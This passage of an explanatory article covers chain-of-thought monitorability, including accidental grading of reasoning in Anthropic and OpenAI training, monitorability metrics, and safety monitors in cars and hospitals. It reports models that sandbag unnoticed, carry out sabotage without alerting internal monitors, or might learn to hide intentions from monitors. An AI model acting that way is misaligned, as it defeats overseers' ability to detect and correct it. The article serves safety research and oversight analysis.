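The number of true detections falls from 40 to 8 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to count cheating without relying on the reasoning, for example by running hidden tests on the code.

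### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7 for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that let reward code read the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all of them in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science, engineering and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

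Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the error had existed for at least two months before the disclosure. In describing the error, Anthropic did not say when or how its staff found it. Anthropic reviews its training environments (the tasks together with the code that scores them) before use, but it describes this review as a search for two problems. These are reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, and mismatches between the prompt and the reward. An environment can pass both checks and still send the wrong text to the grader.

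Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. Two of its tests bear on the question:

- Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance. This indicates that it was not using the exact wording to carry hidden information, but a paraphrase cannot reveal what the original left out.
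- In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without detection, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. This does not show whether the error contributed, because Anthropic had trained the immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, with the same error.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. It also acknowledged that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

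Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* was more critical of the company. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, points out that this was at least the second independent accident. An earlier technical error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed that error in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, but did not notice the much larger one in the same model. Redwood argues that the small error should have led Anthropic to change its process so that the reasoning could not leak again. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to oversight during training, but apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

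Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Its simplest proposal is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive.

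Anthropic's later figures show that the problem continued after the April disclosure. According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released after Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a lower bound and said it aims to reduce the share to below 0.1% with new controls.

How useful Redwood's sample would be depends on the share of episodes affected. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

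| Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's target) | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

This supports Redwood's view that the 8% error was easy to find, provided the person reading the samples knew to look for reasoning text. It also shows that manual reading is nearly useless for errors as small as the earlier one, for which automatic checks are more practical. Redwood thinks the earlier error could still have affected behaviour because it came so late in training.

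Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, and therefore does not treat the accidents as representative of the company's safety work. Anthropic warns that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Redwood also praised Anthropic for its openness and, before OpenAI's own disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward.

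### How researchers measure monitorability

To find out whether such an error has done damage, researchers have to measure monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored, because a better monitor can extract more from the same text.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which would require the chain of thought to reflect the model's computation. A model that multiplies two long numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow it. The monitor fails when it cannot understand the chain of thought or cannot work out something the text omits.

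OpenAI's test suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to find evidence in the chain of thought that this changed the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
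- Outcome-property tests use a property of the result that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. In its basic form it is

g-mean² = true-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

For the cheating model above, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 before training. If training changed only the reasoning, the score would fall to 0.16 × 0.95, or about 0.15. If training reduced the cheating itself, the score would stay at 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its false-positive rate is 100%.

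Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model may behave the same way without the intervention. Suppose it gives a particular wrong answer in 20% of runs without a hint and 50% of runs with one. The hint then accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the wrong answers in the hinted runs, and a monitor cannot be expected to find the hint's influence in the other 40%.

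With few runs, chance can produce an apparent effect. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the true rate is 20% in both groups, the difference has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and nearly half of such problems will show a positive effect by luck. The researchers originally kept every problem that showed a positive effect. They now use 18 runs from each group to select problems with a clear effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so that luck in the selection runs does not inflate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they do not report a score.

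This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the chain of thought contained no intent to underperform that a monitor could detect. From about step 600, too few problems qualified for the researchers to report a score. A monitorability score can therefore fall for a harmless reason, and such tests become less informative as models misbehave less.

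In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Longer chains of thought made monitoring easier, as did asking the model follow-up questions about its answer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

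Monitorability did not fall materially over two large reinforcement-learning runs, and it rose early in both. This was encouraging because ordinary training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning, for example by limiting its length. But two runs are little evidence, and OpenAI did not rule out losses at a larger scale.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI used these tests to investigate an accident in its own training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, language models used as graders had access to the reasoning of the models in training during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (the full records of the model's attempts).

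OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and scanning past runs with it. Nothing had flagged it during training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed to not applying direct optimisation pressure to its reasoning models' chains of thought. The accident shows why a company with such a policy also has to check what its graders receive.

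OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Its evidence came from three sources:

- Graders with access to the chain of thought agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other.
- The monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
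- In separate experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training they tried did not change those properties substantially. All but one experiment had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood mostly agrees. It estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models, and it accepts that the results rule out a large, easily measured effect. It still worries about a small effect on something rare. If two versions of a grader with different prompts disagreed on, say, 3% of trajectories, OpenAI could not have detected an additional 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

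To illustrate the gap, Redwood imagines that a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader lowers the reward only for those. The share of all trajectories with a lower reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or about one in 67,000. Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. If the whole run comprised ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the lower reward would still apply to about 150 million tokens. Over such a run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it. Its reasoning on everything else would look the same, and so would its monitorability score.

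OpenAI's experiments do not settle this case because they tested other properties, and a model may learn to sound more confident faster or slower than it learns to leave out a rare remark. Redwood also argues that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates. The tenfold error weakens that argument, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much because the company keeps the scale of its training secret.

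Redwood puts the probability that the grading made the models suppress such remarks at about 3%. Even if it did, Redwood thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, so the chatbot company's monitor might work about as well as before. The developer would lose more, because it uses the reasoning to find out whether a model has dangerous goals.

After Redwood's initial criticism, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Readers must still take part of the published case on trust. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood thinks a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence would have no reason to find the case convincing.

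### Telling harmless exposure from damage

A grader can receive the chain of thought without using it. Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the Alignment Forum copy of Redwood's post, disagreed about whether the grader used it in Anthropic's case. One argued that only the completed work matters in office or computer tasks, so the reasoning should not have affected the reward. Another replied that a reward model may well score the whole record against general rules of conduct and penalise a stated intention to cheat.

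A grader that is a simple program, such as code that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the correct total, returns the same score whatever the model's reasoning was. But Anthropic reports that the affected reward code sometimes included preference models, which are learned models that score text by how desirable it is. Their scores could easily depend on the reasoning. Anthropic also accepts that the error would have applied "some supervision to chains-of-thought". It has not published how the 8% divides between the two kinds of grader, which would considerably reduce the uncertainty about how often the reasoning affected the score.

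Redwood proposes a direct test. A developer takes a sample of trajectories, changes only the chain of thought, and has the same grader score each one again. If the scores change by no more than they do when the grader scores an identical record twice, the test has found no sign that the reasoning affects the reward. For OpenAI's case, Redwood suggested expressing the effect as

effect of the reasoning = average difference between scores with and without it / standard deviation of the reward

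An average could still miss the rare case that concerns Redwood. If the reasoning lowers the reward of one trajectory in 1,000 by a full point and doesn't affect the others, the average difference is only 0.001. The developer should therefore also run the test on trajectories whose reasoning contains something a grader might object to, where the difference would be a full point.

If the reward does depend on the reasoning, the clearest way to find out whether the model learned anything from this is to repeat the training without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, and compare the two models. The error did damage if both models misbehave equally often but the monitor catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour in the model trained with the error. If the monitor catches the same share in both, that is good evidence that the exposure was harmless for the behaviours tested. The comparison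 provides little evidence about remarks that appear once in thousands of trajectories, so the researchers would have to search both models' reasoning for those separately. Repeating the training of a leading model is expensive, which may be why such comparisons are rare.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor takes fewer resources but is less reliable, because the predecessor may have the same fault. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones. Anthropic notes that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning, so Mythos Preview could have inherited that tendency even without an error in its own training.

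Training on a model's answers can affect its reasoning, even if the grader receives only the answers. Redwood suspects that this spillover and the inheritance from older models may matter more than the small share of accidental grading at OpenAI. It also guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of Anthropic's training but not mainly because of the accidents. Given these possibilities, a developer who has fixed the leak still has to test whether the chain of thought is informative.

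### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The most recent large decline in monitorability has no published link to accidental grading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sandbag unnoticed and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside apparently unrelated text.

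The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports that Astra scores lower than Sol at most output lengths. Short chains of thought are harder to monitor, but Astra's lower scores at the same lengths show that writing less can't be the only cause.

OpenAI cautions that its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to do so. However, OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations also show the decrease in monitorability, according to the system card passage in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

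OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the drop could reflect less misbehaviour, less evidence of it, or both. OpenAI also reports improvements in other alignment tests, which makes a real improvement more likely. It has extended misalignment monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, although Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors.

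The overview does not explain the decrease. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers. These networks run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing the next word. The experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily blame this design for making Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take it further, until models did most of their reasoning without writing it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

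## Safety monitors in vehicles, machines and hospitals

A self-driving car usually has a separate safety monitor, which checks what the driving software does and brakes if a crash is near. Engineers prefer to keep this monitor simple so that they can test it thoroughly once and leave it unchanged while they update the learned driving software. But how well the monitor works depends on the driving software, much as a probe depends on its backbone, so a new version of that software can make an unchanged monitor less effective.

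### How better driving can weaken a monitor

A monitor's coverage is the share of hazardous situations in which it detects the hazard and prevents the accident. If the driving software, or controller, would cause *r* crashes per kilometre on its own, then

crashes per kilometre with the monitor = *r* × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage can be measured once and reused for every new controller. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The monitor had no learned parts. It used a laser scanner, which the controller did not have, to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it triggered emergency braking when the gap became too short.

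Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. In each scenario, it first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drive with the monitor, which they let brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor therefore faced the hazards that the controller had created, and it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

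| Traffic and controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Default, C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default, C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, the monitored vehicle had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. Combining C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured for C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low. In default traffic, the difference between C2 and C5 is small enough to be due to rounding in the published figures. The loss of coverage would not have been apparent from the monitor's false-alarm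 rate, which was 0.7% with C2 and 0.6% with C5.

Suppose a monitor prevents 95% of crashes when a car is stopped straight ahead, but only 20% when a cyclist swerves in from the side.

| Controller | Stopped cars | Swerving cyclists | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| After training, fewer stopped-car hazards | 20 | 20 | 57.5% | 17 |
| After training, also more cyclist hazards | 20 | 30 | 50% | 25 |

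In the second row, coverage falls only because the controller now handles most of the easy cases itself, and the vehicle is safer. Falling coverage therefore doesn't prove harm. The vehicle becomes less safe only if training also creates more hazards that the monitor can't handle, as in the third row. C5 must have created more of these hazards in the heavier traffic, because the rate of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent went up.

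The simulated car drove very badly. Even C5 without the monitor crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues also followed only one sequence of training, so they claim only that the effect can occur and don't estimate how common it is in real vehicles. The vehicle with C5 was still safer than the one with C1. But their result means that a manufacturer has to test the controller and the monitor together after every update to the controller, which takes far more work than testing each separately.

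### Fog, glare and dirty lenses

A vehicle's sensors can also deliver worse data while its software stays the same. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) separates faults in the sensor itself, such as shifted pixels, from changes outside it, such as snow, fog or darkness. Filtering out noise can help with either, and a back-up sensor can replace a faulty one. Neither remedy helps if the picture is sharp but its content has changed, for example when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is first used on people in winter coats.

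In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The evaluation followed crashes in which FSD's degradation detector may have failed. This detector should warn the driver when the camera images are too degraded. According to the trade publication Just Auto, Tesla introduced it as part of a switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. NHTSA has counted nine incidents, one of them fatal.

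NHTSA (2026) has since opened an engineering analysis to assess whether the detector recognises reduced visibility and alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns driving in sun glare, fog and dust. In several of the crashes, according to the regulator's statement in Just Auto, FSD "also lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The same poor images had apparently affected both the driving and the detector meant to warn about them.

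NHTSA was still investigating on July 2, 2026, when it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Nine crashes also can't show how often the detector fails, because crash reports don't include drives on which it warned in time.

It is hard to build such a detector because nobody tells a car on the road whether it has just read a sign correctly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, get around this by spoiling images on purpose:

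1. They took 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs. An existing classifier, the component they wanted to monitor, read 98% of them correctly.
2. They added haze and blur at five strengths each, from none to severe, which gave 25 versions of the whole set, or 102,750 images.
3. They ran the classifier on each version and labelled all the images in that version by its accuracy. Above 70% meant normal driving, 40–70% meant a limited top speed, and below 40% meant handing over to a human or stopping.
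4. They trained a second network, the monitor, to predict this label from the image alone.

For the haze, each pixel becomes a mixture of its old colour and the colour of the haze:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

The image is unchanged at ε = 0 and is only haze at ε = 1. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of the test images. A monitor that always predicted "normal driving" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 versions had that label. The test images had the same artificial haze and blur as the training images, and many were probably other versions of the same photographs. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in real fog. Vardal and colleagues describe the experiment as a first demonstration and plan more realistic ones.

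The labels have two further weaknesses. First, each label describes a set of images rather than a single image. If the classifier reads 75% of the signs in a set correctly, every image in the set counts as normal, including the quarter it misreads. Second, the labels apply to only one classifier. If the manufacturer replaced it with a version that reads clear signs better but tolerates less blur, the monitor would still report normal driving at blur levels where the new classifier fails, unless someone repeated the labelling and training.

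### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous errors

Many researchers instead build detectors for inputs that look unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. With this approach, nobody needs to list in advance what might go wrong. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

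Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. Suppose a car processes 10,000 images of signs, of which 500 are foggy, and misreads 10% of the foggy ones and 1% of the clear ones. That makes 50 errors in fog and 95 in clear weather. A detector of unfamiliar inputs that flagged all 500 foggy images and nothing else would get a perfect score on a test of recognising fog. But it would catch only 50 of the 145 errors, or 34%, and 450 of its 500 alarms would be for signs that the car read correctly.

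A wrong prediction need not be dangerous either. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and keeps a safe distance from it anyway. They therefore try to predict whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement. One of their test cases is an aircraft that steers along the centre line of a runway using a camera and a neural network, and has to stay within 5 metres of the line. They define

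safety metric = distance from the centre line − 5 metres

A metric value of zero or more is a violation. A learned forecaster predicts a range of future values from the metric's recent values, the neural network's recent outputs and operating conditions such as cloud cover. The monitor uses the pessimistic end of that range, so it raises the alarm if the most likely value is −1 metre but the pessimistic one is +0.5 metres.

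Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasters. The best one predicted imminent violations accurately and fast enough for use, both for the aircraft and for a car that had to keep to its lane. The method needs no access to the neural network's internals, which suits a manufacturer that buys the network from a supplier. But the forecaster is trained on the outputs of one network. If the supplier sends an update whose errors look different, the forecaster may no longer recognise the signs of an approaching violation.

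### What a rule-based monitor can't see

A monitor can also check fixed rules instead of learning from examples. FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), the system behind Yang and Wang's pedestrian experiment, works this way. Engineers write a requirement as a formula about signals over time, and a program turns the formula into a small monitor that checks every new camera frame. In the experiment, the rule was that the detector's confidence had to stay high for any nearby pedestrian it had recognised. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed.

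In one simulated drive, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned towards a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged both failures, the second because a nearby pedestrian it had been tracking suddenly disappeared from the detector's output.

Yang and Wang report that their monitor detected 93.5% of failed drives, which is the 29 of 31 mentioned at the start. This rate counts whole drives, so it doesn't measure the share of pedestrians or frames the monitor covered. With only 31 failures, the true rate for such drives could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, somebody who drives twice a day would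 experience an unnecessary emergency response every two weeks on average.

How they counted failures matters more than the small numbers. A drive counted as a failure if the detector's output broke the safety rule, and the monitor checks almost the same rule. The 93.5% therefore shows mainly that the monitor applies its rule correctly. If the detector did something dangerous that the rule does not cover, the drive would not normally have counted as a failure, so it would not have counted as a miss by the monitor either.

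The rule also applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians. The detector does not violate it by failing to recognise a person, or by confidently labelling a person a statue, as in the two missed drives. Yang and Wang propose to close the second gap with a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". This is easy to check in a simulator, which has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A monitor in a real car would have to get that information from another source, such as a second sensor, and if that source were reliable, the rule would be mostly unnecessary.

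Like the emergency brake's coverage in the first experiment, this monitor's coverage applies to only one version of the component it monitors. A new pedestrian detector that wavers less but confuses people with objects more often would satisfy the rule on more drives, so the monitor would raise fewer alarms.

### A component outside the safety analysis

A safety function may rely on software that was never classed as safety-relevant. Carmakers assign strict safety requirements to a component only if a fault in it carries enough risk, and components in the lowest class, QM ("quality management"), have no such requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that classing learned perception software as QM can be a mistake.

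Their main case is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Perception software determines which kind of road the car is on. Suppose the car is on a similar-looking road next to a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the hands-off feature, the driver accepts, and the car follows an incorrect path out of its lane and hits another vehicle.

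A conventional hazard analysis put this software in the QM class, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads. A second analysis, which covered hazards that arise without any malfunction, rated the possible injuries as severe and found that drivers could not always avoid the crash, so the remaining risk needed further assessment. The second analysis is more convincing because a driver may not know which roads the feature is allowed on, and the car has just prompted the driver to let go of the wheel.

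The QM rating also depended on an estimate that cars would rarely be in this situation. According to the classification table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the same hazard would leave the QM class if the situation were one step more common. Selling the car, with no parts changed, in a region with many such roads could therefore change the rating.

This analysis was done on paper. It reports no crashes or measured error rates, and it assumes that the remaining risk is too high. But it identifies a plausible way for an uncontrolled component to get into a safety function. If a team treats the road-recognition software as irrelevant to safety, it may update the software or let its maps go out of date without retesting the decision to offer hands-off driving. Abbaspour and colleagues derive example requirements that include comparing three independent sources (satellite positioning,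 camera and radar) and updating the map at least every 24 hours.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

In hospitals, the learned component often reads patient records instead of camera images. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch these alerts off in April 2020. The model was the same as before the pandemic, but COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and a fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before.

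The sepsis alert failed noticeably, by firing too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared patient numbers and alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In Michigan, nurses complained about the excess alerts, and the hospital paused them within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient.

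It is less clear how much worse the model had become. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. Either way, staff who could no longer deal with all the alerts had a reason to switch the system off.

The model's missed cases were a more serious problem but had attracted less attention. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019 found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already noticed. The article attributes this to the pandemic, which can't be right because the data predate it. Nurses can recognize a false alert when a patient is plainly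 not septic, but when the model misses a case they see no alert, just as they would for a healthy patient.

Later work suggests a reason for the poor results. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it received only data recorded before patients had tests or treatments. It may have been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests they ordered. If so, the doctors' habits are another uncontrolled input. A hospital that told its doctors to wait for an alert before ordering tests could remove the information that triggers the alert.

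Clinical models can also decline over years without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model for intensive care that was trained on patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Out of 100 new patients, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its performance in the original period, the model would miss one more of them and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89. Alerts would rise by six even though the model caught fewer sepsis cases, so a hospital that only counted alerts might conclude that the model had become more cautious.

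Finlayson and colleagues list many ordinary changes that can have such effects, including a new type of blood test, a different system of diagnostic codes, and an update to the records software that redefines a variable. They recommend that hospitals set up a committee to watch for such changes, and that doctors and nurses report alerts that no longer make sense. Such reports worked in Michigan, but they would rarely reveal missing alerts.

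There is still little evidence on how hospitals monitor their models after release. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely studied how such models perform in live use. In 2025, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a monitoring system on several years of hospital records, comparing incoming patients over rolling windows of 14 days. The system detected shifts when the number of certain blood tests changed at one hospital, but not when two other hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, one of the examples on Finlayson's list. Models transferred well from university hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction.

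## Qualifying data and components before a safety function relies on them

Qualification is evidence, gathered before use, that an input or component meets the conditions a safety function relies on. A hospital that introduces a more sensitive blood test knows the date in advance, so it can check its risk models against the new results before the switch. A company that plans to install a new backbone or camera can do the same kind of check. Qualification doesn't help with unplanned changes, such as a pandemic, but every backbone update, fine-tune and compression is planned.

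### Five steps, applied to a guardrail

1. List everything that the safety function depends on, including parts that belong to other teams or suppliers.
2. State what the function assumes about each item.
3. Choose a test of that assumption and an acceptance limit, before seeing any results.
4. Fix the version that passed, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.
5. Name the events that void the result and require a new test.

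The second step determines the test. It turns a list entry, such as "The probe uses version 3 of the backbone," into an assumption that someone can check, such as "Harmless prompts get about the same scores on version 3 as when we set the threshold."

Suppose the chatbot company merges its guardrail and probe into one classifier, which screens each complete prompt using the backbone's internal states. The limits in the table are examples.

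| Item | Assumption | Test and acceptance limit | Events that void the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Prompts get about the same scores as when the company set the thresholds | Score 1,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless stored prompts; catch at least 72.4% and flag at most 1.5% | New weights, fine-tuning, compression, new serving software |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units the backbone processes | The same text gives the same tokens | Compare the tokens of 10,000 stored texts in all supported languages; no differences | New tokenizer file or software library |
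| Prompt template | The same text surrounds the user's message | Compare 200 complete formatted prompts; no differences | Edited system message, new default settings |
| Retrieval index, the searchable store of documents | Retrieved passages do not hide harmful requests | Score harmful prompts with and without passages; lose at most 3 points of true-positive rate | New document source or search method, more or longer passages |
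| Threshold set, one threshold per category of harm | Each threshold gives the intended operating point with the other four items | Calculate both rates for each category; same limits as for the backbone | Any change above, a new language or group of users |

The tokenizer and template tests are exact comparisons, which take minutes and need no labels. If they find a difference, the company has to measure the rates again to find out whether the guardrail has become worse. Three of Shire and Kim's updates changed the text reaching the model as well as the weights, and a comparison like this would have revealed the change in the text at once.

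The retrieval index can't stay fixed, because the company wants current documents in it. The company can instead qualify how documents are added, with a list of approved sources and a maximum passage length, and repeat the test every week on a snapshot of the index. The company has even less control over what users type, so the record can only state the range of messages the test covered, such as English and Spanish messages of up to 2,000 words.

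The company also has to test the five items together. With two versions of each, there are 32 combinations, and a good result for one combination is weak evidence about the others. The company only needs to test the combination that will go live, record its five versions as a single release, and have the application check its versions against that list whenever it starts.

All this assumes that developers can freeze a version of the guardrail. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) covers only components that finish learning before the system enters service. The group behind it, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, considered this restriction pragmatic for certification. A guardrail that keeps learning from user reports drifts from the behaviour its developers tested, so earlier test results apply to it less and less.

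### How many test cases a limit needs

The odd-looking figure of 72.4% allows for chance. Suppose the company wants to be fairly sure that the true-positive rate is at least *L*. With *n* harmful test prompts, a suitable pass mark is

pass mark = *L* + 1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*)

For *L* = 70% and *n* = 1,000, this gives a pass mark of 72.4%. A guardrail whose true rate is exactly 70% has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that still catches 75% has about a 97% chance. With only 200 prompts, the pass mark rises to 75.3%, and a guardrail that still catches 75% would fail about half the time.

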